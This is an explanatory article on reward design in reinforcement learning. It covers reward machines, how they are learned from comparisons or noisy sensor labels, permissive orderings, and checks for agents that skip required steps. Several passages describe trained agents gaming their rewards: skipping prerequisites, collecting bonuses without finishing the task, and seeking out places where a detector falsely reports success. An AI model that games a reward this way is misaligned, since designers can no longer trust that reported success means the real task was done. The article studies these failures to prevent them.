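In the corridor, the teacher rates "nothing", "coffee" and "office" as equally good, so all three get the same unknown value x. The teacher prefers "coffee, office" to "office", so "coffee, office" gets a different value y, with y > x. "Nothing" and "coffee" have the same value, but they need separate stages because adding "office" gives x after "nothing" and y after "coffee". A constraint solver finds the numbers at the end. If only 0 and 1 are allowed, x is 0 and y is 1.

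Hsiung and colleagues ran REMAP 100 times on each of 14 tasks from the office and Minecraft-style worlds. When the teacher could check each proposed machine exactly, REMAP always learned the correct one. It needed about 0.21 × N ln N comparisons for N sequences, or roughly 1,460 for 1,000 sequences. A teacher who gave numbers instead of comparisons would have answered 1,000 queries.

They also tested a more realistic teacher, who checks each machine on a random sample of sequences. REMAP learned the correct machine more often when the samples were larger. The teacher has to sample at least 369 sequences for the first check, and more for each later one, to be 95% sure that the final machine is wrong on at most 1% of sequences.

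That guarantee does not rule out rewarding skipped steps, because the 1% is a share of the sequences that the teacher samples. If fewer than 1% of them reach the final step without the prerequisite, a machine that rewards every skip can still meet the standard. An agent trained on that machine would then look for those sequences.

The teacher in these tests was a program that never contradicted itself, and Hsiung and colleagues leave the problem of inconsistent answers to later work. L* and REMAP both treat a contradiction as a sign of a missing stage, so a careless answer can make them add a stage that the task doesn't have, much as random rewards did in Corazza and colleagues' mining task.

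### When nobody skips the step in the data

The main objection to all these methods is that a program can learn that a step is necessary only from episodes in which the agent skips it. If every labelled delivery in the corridor includes coffee, the labels fit "reward any arrival at the office" as well as they fit the intended rule. An algorithm that searches for the smallest machine will return the first rule, because that rule needs only one stage.

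Random exploration of the corridor would avoid this problem, since two episodes in three reach the office without coffee, but demonstrations by competent people would not, because they always get the coffee. Even knowing the ideal behaviour in every situation may not be enough to identify the reward machine. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) and *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) infer machines from an agent's policy without any reward data, and the 2026 method also needs no list of events. The 2026 paper calls the problem "ill-posed" because several machines can make the same policy optimal.

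For example, suppose one reward machine gives 0.3 for reaching the office without coffee and 1 for reaching it with coffee, while another gives 0 and 1. Under both, the best policy from every cell of the corridor is to fetch coffee first, so you can't tell from the policy which one the designer intended. But in a building where the office is one step away and the coffee machine is 20 steps away, an agent trained on the first reward machine would skip the coffee.

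Designers can deliberately collect the missing episodes. Early and colleagues suggest that their model might have avoided its fault if they had also selected trajectories that visited the treasure without the key. But a designer would have to suspect that the key matters before looking for such trajectories, and could perhaps write the rule down at that point. A less demanding method is to take a good episode, leave out one event at a time and have people judge the results. An episode with ten events would need only ten extra judgements, though some combinations of missing events would remain untested.

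Another approach is to find the reward model's gaps by training an agent on it. If the model rewards the direct walk, the agent will soon take it, and people can then give that episode a lower rating and retrain the model. People don't have to guess the prerequisite in advance, but they do have to watch the new episodes and notice what is missing. Early and colleagues recommend repeated rounds of this kind but did not test them.

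A written rule can also do the judging. Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues (2025), in *RLAF*, use a finite automaton to rank trajectories, and train a reward model on the rankings. One of their scores is

w_s × (subgoals completed in order) − w_d × (distance to the next subgoal),

with w_s much larger than w_d. If the weights are 10 and 1, delivering coffee in the corridor scores 20. Walking straight to the office scores −6, because the visit doesn't count and the machine is six cells away. That is worse than the −4 for ending the episode back in cell 4 without having visited either place.

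The automaton can judge any number of episodes, including ones that skip a step, and the designer doesn't have to decide how much reward to give each step. Alinejad and colleagues report that their method often did better than reward machines. The method doesn't help a designer who can't state the order, because the automaton already encodes that order. The paper's proof that the agent learns a nearly optimal policy assumes sufficient exploration, so even with a perfect judge, the agent has to try enough wrong orders for the reward model to learn from them.

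## Leaving the route free, wholly or in part

Bonuses, records, reward machines and learned reward models are all ways of getting an agent to complete the earlier steps of a task. In section 3.2 of their textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (second edition, 2018), Sutton and Barto argue that the reward is the wrong place for instructions about such steps. They write that the reward is for telling a robot "what you want it to achieve, not how you want it achieved".

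Their example is a chess program, which they think should earn reward only for winning. If it also earned reward for taking pieces or controlling the centre of the board, it might find a way to take pieces but still lose the game. The corridor agent that kept collecting coffee and never delivered it had the same problem.

Sutton and Barto recommend putting what designers know about the route into the agent's starting policy or its first estimates of how good each state is, because experience can correct those. Wiewiora showed that potential-based shaping is equivalent to setting those first estimates. A mistaken hint in either place slows training but doesn't change what the agent is trying to do, as a mistaken reward would.

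The other argument for leaving the route free is that the agent may find a better one. The Go program AlphaGo received a reward of 1 for winning a game, −1 for losing and nothing for the moves in between. Its designers supplied human knowledge through the starting policy, which they had trained to predict experts' moves. In its second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played Move 37, which surprised human experts and was pivotal. DeepMind (2020) attributes the move to a correct specification of the task. A reward for playing as experts do would have discouraged it. But Go is an unusually favourable case, because the rules already prevent illegal moves and a win is worth the same however the program gets it.

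When the corridor has a second coffee machine in cell 5, needlessly requiring the agent to visit cell 0 cuts the best return from 0.9 to 0.387, and the office gets the same coffee later.

Sutton and Barto qualify their advice near the end of the book, where they say that an agent with limited time, computation or information may get closer to the designer's goal if its reward differs from that goal. They compare this to evolution, which gave animals a liking for certain tastes because animals can't directly assess how nutritious most foods are. So rewarding a subgoal can be justified, but the designer has to check that the agent still achieves the real goal.

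### Is the outcome worth the same without the step?

DeepMind describes clever solutions and exploits as lying on a spectrum, with no objective way to separate them. For any skipped step, a designer can still ask whether the outcome is worth the same without it.

Suppose there is already fresh coffee on the office desk. If the designer only wants coffee in the office, skipping the machine loses nothing of value, so it is a legitimate shortcut. It would not be legitimate if the coffee were cold or belonged to somebody else.

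The agent also has to be able to tell when the shortcut is available. Suppose that coffee is already on the desk in a fraction p of episodes, that the agent can't see the desk from the corridor, and that entering the office still ends the episode. The reward is 1 if the office has coffee at the end. Walking straight to the office returns 0.9p on average, and fetching coffee first returns 0.387. Once p is above about 0.43, the agent's best policy is never to fetch coffee, so the office ends up without coffee whenever the desk was empty. An agent that could see the desk would take the shortcut only when it worked.

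A door left open is similar. If the designer only wants the agent to reach the next room, walking through without the key is fine. But if the agent was supposed to bring the key to someone in that room, as with the key that stood for a drone's supplies, arriving without it is a failure.

An agent that reaches the office empty-handed fails the test, because the office has no coffee. But Sutton and Barto's principle doesn't justify the original corridor reward, because that reward depended only on the agent's location. Once the reward checks for the coffee, the designer doesn't have to specify the order, because the agent can't deliver coffee it hasn't picked up.

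### Steps that leave no trace in the outcome

The main objection is that some steps matter even though the end state doesn't show whether they happened. Suppose a robot shreds boxes of old files and is supposed to check each box first for documents that the office must keep. If one box in 100 contains such a document, then in the other 99 cases the result is the same with or without the check. (A software agent that issues a refund without checking whether the customer is entitled to it can be in the same position.)

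The designer should apply the test across all the boxes that the robot would shred unchecked, because the robot can't identify which kind of box it has until it looks. Outcomes aren't worth the same across all those boxes. Applying the test after the fact to just one of the 99 boxes would wrongly classify the missing check as a legitimate shortcut.

Defenders of outcome-based rewards can reply that a lost document is part of the outcome, so the reward should include a penalty for it. This works only if the penalty is large enough. Suppose that one box in 100 contains documents the office needs. Shredding a box safely earns a reward of 1, destroying needed documents brings a penalty of L, and checking delays the reward by one step, with a discount factor of 0.9. Checking then returns 0.9, while not checking returns 0.99 − 0.01L on average, so checking is better only if L is above 9. With a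 penalty of 5, the robot maximizes its reward by never checking, and it destroys documents in one box out of 100. Even with a sufficient penalty, a robot that learns by trial and error has to destroy some documents, or simulated ones, before it learns that checking is worthwhile.

A designer who doesn't want to rely on that calculation can make "the box was checked" part of the required end state. This is another use of a record of earlier steps, and a large enough record can capture any requirement about history, so the designer can always do this. But because the method works for any requirement, it doesn't settle which steps to require. The designer still has to work out which steps matter in themselves, or guard against something too rare or too harmful for the agent to learn by experience, and which are just one way of getting the job done.

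### Requiring only some of the order

Most tasks have some steps that must happen in order and others that can happen in any order, so a designer can enforce the orderings that matter and leave the rest to the agent. Alechina and Logan give a reward machine for an agent that must collect coffee and mail, in either order, before going to the office. The machine has separate stages for when the agent has nothing, only coffee, only mail, and both.

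A task with n steps needs n + 1 stages if the order is fixed but 2ⁿ if the steps can be done in any order, as with the counter and the flags for errands in the corridor.

Partial orders fall in between because some combinations can't occur. To get a gem in one of the Minecraft-style tasks, the agent gets wood, uses a workbench, gets iron, uses a toolshed and then uses the axe it has made. It can get the iron at any time before using the toolshed. Until then, it may have completed none, one or both of the first two steps, with or without the iron, which gives six stages. Using the toolshed and using the axe add one each, making eight.

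| Task | Steps | Stages, fixed order | Stages, necessary order only | Stages, any order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee and mail, then office | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Get a gem | 5 | 6 | 8 | 32 |
| Ten errands, then office | 11 | 12 | 1,025 | 2,048 |

Leaving the iron free adds two stages to the gem task. For the ten errands, almost all the extra stages remain, because only the office visit has a fixed place. In practice, someone has to work out which orderings are necessary, and the agent has to learn what to do in many stages.

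### Allowing every plan that works

In *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines*, Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2024) use a program to work out the necessary orderings. The designer lists the high-level actions, what must be true before each one, and what each one changes. In their main example, an agent has to build a bridge. It can process wood and iron in a factory to make an iron bridge, or wood and grass in a toolshed to make a rope bridge.

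The program then searches for every *partial-order plan*, which is a set of actions together with only those orderings that the plan needs:

1. It starts with the goal and picks a condition that nothing yet makes true.
2. It chooses an action that makes the condition true, or uses the starting situation if the condition already holds there.
3. It records a *causal link*, which states the reason for including the action. For example, the agent gets iron so that it will have iron when it uses the factory.
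4. If another action in the plan would undo that condition, the program puts it before or after the two linked actions.
5. When every condition has a source, it saves the plan, then goes back and tries the other choices.

This gives two partial-order plans, one for each type of bridge. Each plan lets the agent gather that bridge's two materials in either order, so there are four possible sequences. The *maximally permissive reward machine* accepts all four. The agent gets −1 for every step until it reaches the goal, so the quickest sequence earns the highest total reward.

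The causal links are a mechanical version of the shortcut test. If coffee is already on the desk at the start, the program can satisfy the goal "coffee in the office" without a fetching action; otherwise every plan must include one, because delivering coffee requires having it. But the program treats a step as necessary only if the conditions the designer listed require it. Shredding a box doesn't physically require checking it first, so the most permissive machine will let the robot skip the check unless the designer lists it as a condition.

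Varricchione and colleagues prove that the best policy under this machine earns at least as much reward as the best policy under a machine built from any single plan, because the permissive machine accepts everything the narrower one does. They also prove that the agent can learn the quickest overall way to achieve the goal if some plan on the list matches it. The machine is "maximally permissive" only about the routes that the designer's description makes possible. If the designer forgot that grass can be used for bridges, the machine would not allow a rope bridge, however quick it was to build.

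The experiments used three tasks: building a bridge, collecting gold with the help of a bridge, and collecting either gold or a gem. Each task had ten maps of 41 by 41 cells, and each agent trained for 10 million steps. On all three tasks, agents with the permissive machine ended up with higher rewards than the combined results for agents with a single partial-order plan, which did better than agents with a single fixed sequence.

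On one map for the gold-or-gem task, the permissive agent chose the gem and finished in 60 steps, the same as an agent whose machine allowed only the gem plan. An agent that had to use a rope bridge took 63, and one that had to use an iron bridge hadn't finished the task by the end of training. So the permissive machine did no better than the right single plan, but the designer didn't have to know which plan that was.

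The researchers chose maps on which the best plan depends on where the agent starts, which favours flexibility. They left out an agent without a reward machine because earlier work suggested that it would learn too little to be useful. The experiment compares stricter and looser orders, but doesn't show how an agent with no order would have done.

Flexibility also slowed learning, with the permissive agents taking longer to reach their final performance on every task, especially gold-or-gem. The list of plans can grow exponentially with the number of actions, and the machine keeps separate stages for different routes to the same situation, such as getting wood and then iron or iron and then wood. For five steps in any order, the machine needs 326 stages if it tracks the sequence so far, compared with 32 if it tracks only which steps are done.

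### Learning one skill for each step

Levina, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks*, try to reduce this cost. Their running example is an agent that must bring boxes to a station, one at a time and in any order. They make three changes to the ordinary reward machine:

- In a *numeric* machine, the designer writes a counter for the uncollected boxes instead of listing every stage. A program expands it into a form that the agent can learn from.
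- In an *agenda* machine, each stage has a label that gives the subtasks still to do. The program merges stages with the same label, so it no longer matters in which order the agent did the earlier ones.
- In a *coupled* machine, a stage with several remaining subtasks splits into one stage for each, and the agent is in all of them at once.

The last change reduces what the agent has to learn. An ordinary learner needs a separate set of estimates for every combination of finished and unfinished boxes. With a coupled machine, the agent learns one skill for reaching each box and one for reaching the station, so the number of skills grows linearly with the number of boxes. Every step can improve the agent's estimates for all the remaining subtasks.

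The agent also has to choose the order of its subtasks. For each subtask it could do next, it stores the smallest number of steps it has ever taken to finish the whole task from that point, and it picks the subtask with the lowest number. In an example with two boxes, the lowest number is 12 steps when starting with box 1 and 10 when starting with box 2, so the agent starts with box 2.

Doing each subtask as fast as possible can make the whole task slower, as it did for the hierarchical method of Toro Icarte and colleagues. Levina and colleagues therefore make the reward for a subtask depend on the length of the whole episode. The agent earns the full reward of 1 only if the episode is as short as the best one so far.

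They compared their method with ordinary Q-learning and with counterfactual experience on three kinds of task, running each method ten times for a million steps:

- bringing two to eight boxes to a station on a 10-by-10 grid
- delivering coffee to two to six offices without stepping on decorations
- touching two to five moving balls of given colours without touching any others

The new method learned fastest on all of them. With more than five boxes, the ordinary reward machines were so large that the program ran out of memory. The running time of the new method grew linearly with the number of subtasks, while the time for counterfactual experience grew exponentially. In the task with moving balls, the agent may have to slow down before one ball to be ready for the next. The new method converged to worse policies on this task when Levina and colleagues gave it a fixed reward for each subtask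 instead.

The method is designed for environments in which an action always has the same effect. In other environments, one lucky episode could leave a very low step count in the agent's table, and the agent would keep choosing that order even if it usually took more steps. Levina and colleagues plan to use the expected number of steps instead of the smallest. Their results suggest that an agent can choose the order without learning every combination separately, at least when the environment is predictable.

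### Steps the agent can't skip but may never find

Leaving the route free is safest when the environment itself enforces the necessary steps, as a locked door does. The remaining risk is that the agent never completes those steps and so never receives the reward.

Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025) study this problem in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*. They treat the environment as a network of states linked by possible moves. A *bottleneck* is a smallest possible set of moves such that every route from the start to the goal includes at least one of them. If none of those moves earns more than the ordinary reward for a step, the bottleneck has *zero-incentive dynamics*.

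In the original corridor, fetching coffee isn't a bottleneck, because the agent can reach the office without it. With the coffee flag in place and a reward only for arriving with coffee, the move into cell 0 becomes an unrewarded bottleneck. (By this definition, so is the first move from cell 4 to cell 3, so the definition doesn't distinguish a meaningful subtask from an ordinary stretch of corridor.)

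Molinghen and Lenaerts use a small grid to show that the rarity of rewards is a poor measure of how hard such tasks are, though researchers often cite it as the reason they are hard. Of the grid's 101 possible moves, 3 lead to the goal and earn a reward. Removing up to four unrewarded moves increased the share of moves that earn a reward, but an agent moving at random reached the goal less often.

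The main experiment used a grid world with four agents and three coloured lasers. An agent can safely stand in a beam of its own colour and block it so that the others can pass. An agent that enters a beam of another colour dies, which gives a reward of −1 and ends the episode. Collecting a gem or reaching the exit gives a reward of 1, and getting past a laser gives none. The agents can't all leave unless they block lasers for one another.

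Molinghen and Lenaerts trained five learning methods for 4 million steps, with 16 runs each. VDN, QMIX and QPLEX are general methods for agents that work together, while HAVEN and MASER are designed to identify useful subgoals and direct the agents towards them. None of the five learned to complete the task, and HAVEN and MASER did no better than VDN. Molinghen and Lenaerts suspect that these two methods can identify a subgoal only if reaching it earns some reward.

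They then added potential-based bonuses for the first time each agent crossed each laser. All five methods now learned to get every agent to the exit. These bonuses fit Sutton and Barto's advice because they guide learning without changing which policy is best. But the designer has to know the steps to provide the bonuses. The agents with bonuses also received a record of the lasers they had crossed, which may account for some of the improvement.

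On a smaller map with two lasers, Molinghen and Lenaerts also delayed the bonus by up to four steps after each crossing and ran VDN 30 times for each delay. The agents did better the sooner the bonus came, although the number of bonuses was the same.

Molinghen and Lenaerts conclude that no existing method overcomes the problem, a broad claim to base on five methods and one map. They didn't test bonuses for visiting unfamiliar states, for example. They do give reasons why finding the steps automatically is difficult. Some methods look for what successful episodes have in common, but here the agents have none. Another method builds a map of the states the agents have visited and looks for narrow passages in it. On a simple grid with one passage, this method worked well for one agent and less clearly for two, but with three it didn't find the passage.

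## When the detector of a step is wrong

Every way of enforcing an order depends on a detector that reports whether the earlier step happened. In a real building, the corridor's detector might be a camera, a weight sensor or a model that interprets images, and it would sometimes report "coffee picked up" when the agent had picked up nothing. The agent could then earn the full reward for arriving without coffee, even if the required order was specified correctly.

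### Errors in the reward and errors in the agent's record

The detector's reports may go to the reward, to the agent or to both, and errors do different harm in each place.

Suppose a reward machine gets its events from a camera, and each time the agent enters cell 5, the camera mistakes something there for coffee with probability f. Walking straight to the office then returns 0.9f on average, which beats the 0.387 from fetching coffee if f is above about 0.43. If the agent can observe the machine's stage, it can exploit a much lower error rate. It can step into cell 5, continue to the office if the camera has made its mistake, and otherwise turn back and fetch coffee. The detour costs two steps, so this plan returns 0.9f + 0.314(1 − f) on average, which beats fetching coffee directly if f is above about 0.126. If the camera errs one time in seven, for example, the agent does best to try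 for a false report first. Training pushes the agent towards places where the camera errs, because finding one raises its return.

Now suppose the reward is always correct, but a trained agent relies on a faulty detector to track which stage it has reached. The agent walks left until the detector reports coffee, then turns round. If false reports occur with probability 0.05 in each of cells 3, 2 and 1, the agent turns back too early in about 14% of episodes. These errors lower its return, so an agent that also encountered them in training could learn to allow for them.

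### Three ways to track the stage

*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies only errors in the agent's record. Its agents receive the correct reward throughout training but never observe for certain which events occurred.

In their gold-mining task, a robot on a small grid has to dig up gold and then deliver it to a depot, for a reward of 1. Four cells contain gold and two contain iron pyrite, which is worthless. The robot can't reliably tell the metals apart. It has a fixed estimate, for each cell, of the probability that digging there produces gold, and for one of the pyrite cells the estimate is 0.6. Li and colleagues compare three ways of working out whether the robot has gold yet:

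- With *hard guesses*, the robot treats an event as real if its probability is at least 0.5. One dig in the 0.6 cell therefore puts the machine in its "gold" stage with no doubt attached.
- With *independent updates*, the robot keeps a probability for each stage, called its belief, and revises it after every step as though each detection were separate evidence.
- With *direct prediction*, a model estimates the probability of each stage from the whole history, so it can take account of detections that share the same error. In the gold-mining task, the researchers get this effect by updating the belief only the first time the robot digs in a cell.

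### Counting one error several times

Under independent updates, a dig in a cell rated p changes the belief b that the robot has gold to b + (1 − b)p. Repeated digs in the 0.6 cell have this effect:

| Digs in the same cell | Belief with independent updates | Belief if each cell counts once | Gold obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | None |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.6 | None |
| 3 | 0.936 | 0.6 | None |

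The calculation wrongly treats repeated digs in the same cell as independent. The cell either contains gold or it doesn't, so all the digs there succeed or fail together. Digging in a different cell does help. One dig in the 0.6 cell and one in a cell rated 0.3 give a belief of 0.72 that at least one finds gold, provided that the errors in the two cells are unrelated.

The trained robots behaved as this arithmetic suggests. With hard guesses, the robot typically dug in the 0.6 cell and went straight to the depot with pyrite. With independent updates, it dug repeatedly in the same cells before leaving. With direct prediction, it dug in several different cells. Li and colleagues plot the returns as learning curves averaged over eight runs and don't list final values.

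The robot dug repeatedly even though the true reward gave it nothing for doing so. If the reward were also based on the robot's belief that it had gold, training would reinforce the mistake. Suppose the reward for delivering equaled the probability the robot currently assigned to having gold. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.99, a robot that used only the 0.6 cell would do best to dig there five times before leaving.

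### What an ideal detector would fix

Li and colleagues call a tracking method *consistent* if some ideal detector would make it produce the correct probability of each stage after every possible history. They prove the following:

| Method | Consistent if the agent observes the full state | Consistent if it observes only part |
|---|---|---|
| Hard guesses | Yes | No |
| Independent updates | Yes | No |
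| Direct prediction | Yes | Yes |

Hard guesses fail in the last column because they can't represent a stage that is 50% likely, while independent updates fail because they can't correct an earlier belief. Suppose a lid hides the contents of the agent's cup, so the probability that it holds coffee is 0.5. Removing the lid then reveals that the cup was always empty. The correct probability is now 0, but the corridor's reward machine has no rule that leads from "coffee" back to "no coffee", so the belief stays at 0.5 or above.

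A method marked "yes" in the table can still fail when the detector is wrong. In the gold-mining task, the robot observes its full state, so all three methods count as consistent, but two of them failed with the robot's actual detector.

### Red lights and dirty dishes

The other three tasks used neural networks as detectors. Li and colleagues trained them on 2,000 episodes of random behaviour per task, labelled with the true events and stages. The trained agents behaved like this:

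| Task | Hard guesses | Independent updates | Direct prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch a package without running a red light | Reverses through the junction, even on red | Waits for green | Waits for green |
| Make sure three kitchen chores are done, then leave | Cleans the kitchen | Often stays outside the kitchen | Cleans the kitchen |
| Touch the pillar of a named colour, then enter a portal | Learns the task | Learns the task | Learns the task |

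In the traffic task, the agent's camera faces forwards, so the agent can't see the light while reversing. The light is red less than half the time, so a detector that always commits to the most likely answer guesses that it isn't red and records no violation. The true reward includes a penalty for running a red light, but the agent only receives it after getting home, and the agent's record doesn't show what caused the penalty.

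In the kitchen task, each chore has a one-in-three chance of being done at the start, and the agent can't check from outside. If the agent updates its belief independently at each step, it counts every step outside as another chance that the chore was already done, so its belief after t steps is 1 − (2/3)ᵗ. After ten steps, the belief is 0.98 for each chore and about 0.95 for all three together. The true probability that all three are done is 1/27, or about 0.04. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, had already described both problems.

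In the kitchen, hard guesses succeeded by luck. The chance that a chore was already done was one in three, which is less than one half, so the agent treated every chore as undone and went in to look. In the pillar task, agents could move closer to a pillar when it was unclear whether they had touched it, and the researchers think this made up for the weaker tracking methods.

Direct prediction did about as well on every task as an agent that observed the true stage. An agent with a recurrent network but no reward machine made little progress on any task, despite receiving the same correct rewards. But direct prediction needs training data labelled with the specific task's true stages, and Li and colleagues warn that such data may contain too few examples of rare transitions.

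### Learning a reward machine from noisy labels

A designer who doesn't know the order has a harder problem, because a program has to learn the machine from the same unreliable reports. Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*, introduced a method for this called Prob-IRM:

1. Each event has a sensor with known error rates. From the sensor's reading and the event's usual frequency, the program calculates the probability that the event happened.
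2. It generates possible versions of each recorded episode, and includes each event with its calculated probability. An event rated 0.9 appears in about nine versions out of ten.
3. It labels each version with the episode's outcome, which is success, failure or unfinished.
4. A program called ILASP, which learns logical rules from examples, looks for the machine with the lowest total cost. The cost is the length of the rules plus a penalty for every version that the machine doesn't explain. Versions that occur more often have larger penalties.
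5. The agent trains with this machine and tracks its stage by independent updates. If the machine's predictions disagree too much with the actual outcomes, the program learns a new machine and the agent starts training again.

One false report can cause L* and REMAP to learn the wrong machine, whereas Prob-IRM can leave a rare contradiction unexplained in exchange for a penalty. But evidence for a real prerequisite may also be rare, in which case the machine with the lowest penalty may omit that prerequisite.

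The method assumes the program knows each episode's outcome for certain. The sensors may be wrong about whether the agent picked up coffee, but a separate, reliable signal shows whether the whole task succeeded. But during training, the agent's reward comes from its belief about the stage, so the experiments have errors in both the reward and the agent's record.

Parać and colleagues tested three tasks on the office floor: deliver coffee, deliver coffee and mail, and visit four places in order. They made the sensor for the first required event unreliable (both the coffee and mail sensors in the second task), so that a positive reading was correct 90%, 80% or 50% of the time. Agents with learned machines often did as well as agents with hand-written ones. The exceptions were the coffee-and-mail task at 50% and the four-place task at 80% and 50%. When every sensor in the coffee task was unreliable,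 the runs at 50% didn't finish within 24 hours, and the lowest practical setting was about 75%.

### What the 2026 version changes

In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) replace the agent's table of estimates with a neural network, so the agent can use exact beliefs instead of rounded ones and handle continuous movement. The program also generates extra examples from its previous machine. A well-trained agent keeps repeating the same few routes, so without these examples the program might treat older evidence about other routes as noise. The program now replaces a machine only if the new one scores better.

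The 2026 paper still assumes that outcomes are certain, and suggests that a person could supervise the task and assess completion accurately. It also assumes that the probability of each event depends only on that event's sensor.

Under the paper's reward rule, the agent earns at each step the increase in its belief that the task is complete, minus the increase in its belief that the task has failed. In the corridor, the agent would earn about 0.65 for entering the office with a belief of 0.65 in "coffee", whether or not there was any coffee.

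An example in the paper shows how easily such a belief arises. The office floor has 108 cells, two of which have coffee machines, and the coffee sensor is right 99% of the time in every cell. If the agent visited each cell 100 times, the sensor would fire about 198 times at the machines and 106 times elsewhere. So after a single detection, the probability that the agent is at a coffee machine is only 0.65. If the agent stays put and gets the same reading twice more, treating the readings as independent raises its belief to 0.88 and then 0.96.

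Parac and colleagues acknowledge this problem but say it had little practical impact in their experiments. Those experiments measured the agents' returns, though, not how often an agent earned belief-based reward after skipping a step. Knowing each episode's outcome for certain offers some protection, because a wrong belief at the end of an episode counts towards learning a new machine. But a new machine changes the rules, even though the fault may be in the sensor.

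The researchers repeated the office tasks and added three in which the agent touches moving coloured balls, with positive readings correct 100%, 90% or 80% of the time. They compared Prob-IRM with a hand-written machine, with ISA, a learner that takes every sensor reading as correct, and with a recurrent network:

| Task | Prob-IRM | ISA | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee; coffee and mail | Solved at every noise level | Solved only without noise | Not solved |
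| Four places in order | Solved, but less reliably at 80% | Solved only without noise | Not solved |
| Three balls (two tasks) | Solved at every noise level | Much worse with noise | Slower |
| Four balls in order | Solved at every noise level | Not solved | Not solved |

ISA failed on the last task even without noise, probably because the test setup gave it too many examples at once. The comparison otherwise supports taking uncertainty into account. Parac and colleagues also cite work by Nodari in which wrong labels led agents to skip necessary subtasks.

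When every agent had sensors at the 80% level, performance was high for sequences of up to three places, began to fall at four and dropped sharply at five. If each required detection has an independent 80% chance of being correct, all the detections are correct in 51% of episodes for a three-place sequence and 33% for a five-place sequence.

When all the sensors in the coffee task were unreliable, the learned machine did better than the hand-written one. Each step adds a little to the belief that an event has happened, even when no sensor fires. With the 99% sensor, 500 steps without a detection would raise the belief in "coffee" to about 9%. With less reliable sensors, the hand-written machine could build up enough false belief to end the episode early, while the learned machine built it up more slowly. So the machine that describes the task correctly isn't always the best with a poor detector.

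The researchers also tried detectors trained on 1,000 random episodes, which may be closer to what a designer would have. Their average F1 scores were 0.72 for the office and 0.59 for decorations. F1 accounts for both missed events and false reports, and a perfect detector scores 1. With these detectors, agents performed suboptimally whether their machine was learned or hand-written.

### Better sensors, second sensors and doubt

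When the event is rare, most of the harm comes from false reports, so a better sensor helps most if it reduces those. In the office-floor example, eliminating missed detections would leave the probability that a detection means coffee at about 0.65, while reducing false reports from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to about 0.95.

A second sensor that works differently can help even more. Suppose a scale in the gripper detects the weight of a full cup, also with 99% accuracy. If its errors are unrelated to the camera's, the probability of coffee when both sensors fire is about 0.995. A second reading from the same camera could add almost nothing, for the same reason that a second dig in the pyrite cell did. But a cup of water might weigh as much as a cup of coffee, and an agent rewarded based on the scale's readings has an incentive to find such substitutes.

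All these probabilities assume that the agent visits each cell about as often as the designer expected, but training changes where the agent goes. If the sensor reliably misfires in one corner and the agent learns to go there, almost every detection may be false, even though the sensor's average accuracy across the building is still 99%.

Carrying uncertainty forward, as direct prediction does, helps an agent whose reward is correct, because the agent can look again from a better angle, dig in another cell or wait for a green light. It helps less when the reward comes from the same detector, because a belief of 0.65 then earns partial reward for a step that may not have happened. Li and colleagues used the safest arrangement in these studies, with a trustworthy source of reward during training and uncertain detectors only for the agent's record. A designer who has only one excellent detector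 should use it for the reward.

### Consequences for the five views

These results suggest that writing down the order of steps is not enough, because a flag, a formula and a reward machine all pass on the detector's mistakes. This probably explains RM-VLM's weak result with the drawer and window. The results still support giving the agent the structure of the task, since agents with reward machines usually coped with noise better than recurrent networks did.

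Bonuses are more vulnerable to false reports than reward machines are, because a false report gives the agent a bonus immediately, while a reward machine that rewards only delivery still requires the agent to go to the office. A person judging a whole trajectory can disregard an earlier report of coffee if the cup is empty at the end, which independent updates can't do. A learned judge doesn't necessarily disregard such reports. The reward model of Early and colleagues drifted towards the "has key" state while the agent waited in the treasure zone, much as independent updates did outside the kitchen.

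Letting the agent choose its own route helps most when the designer can inspect the outcome, because one careful check of the cup at the office can replace several unreliable reports along the way. The designer of the box-shredding robot still depends on a detector to tell whether the robot checked each box before shredding it.

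## How to find out whether an agent is skipping a step

When a reward doesn't require a step, the training curve gives no sign that the agent is skipping it, because the skipping agent earns as much as the careful one, or more. The designer has to look for the omission on purpose:

1. Before training, write down two histories with the same ending, one with the step and one without, and calculate the return of each.
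2. After training, log the events in each episode. Count how often the agent succeeds, and how often it succeeds after doing the step.
3. Make the step impossible and see whether the agent still succeeds.
4. If the agent does skip the step, find out why, because several faults produce the same behaviour.

The corridor is the example of fetch-then-deliver. For key-then-door, suppose somebody on the far side of the door in *Door Key* needs the key, so an agent that reaches the green square without the key has failed.

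### Comparing two histories by hand

In the corridor example, we compare the direct walk with the walk by way of the coffee machine. Under the original reward, their returns are 0.9 and 0.387. The reward fails because the designer wants the second walk to be worth more. Without discounting, the returns are equal, so the reward still fails. When the state includes the coffee flag and the reward depends on it, the returns are 0 and 0.387, and the reward passes.

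In the key example, suppose the agent has a limit of 100 steps. Walking through an open door to the square takes 10 steps and earns 1 − 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.91. Fetching the key first takes 18 steps and earns 0.838. The reward fails here too, but only if the agent can reach the square without the key. It can't as long as the door starts locked and the wall has no gap. By writing down both histories, the designer can see which facts about the environment the reward relies on.

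Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, recommend this kind of comparison as one of eight "sanity checks" for rewards. They compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Nearly everyone would rank the parked car higher. They could calculate both returns for nine published reward functions without training an agent, and seven of the nine gave the crash the higher return.

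One pair is not enough. A bonus of 0.8 for every entry into cell 0 would pass this test, because it makes the coffee walk worth more than the direct one, but the agent would earn the most by collecting coffee forever and never delivering it. The designer should also write down a history in which the agent repeats the step, one in which it does the step but never finishes the task, and a same-ending pair from each place where the agent might start. Early and colleagues tested a learned reward model in a similar way, using hand-written probes.

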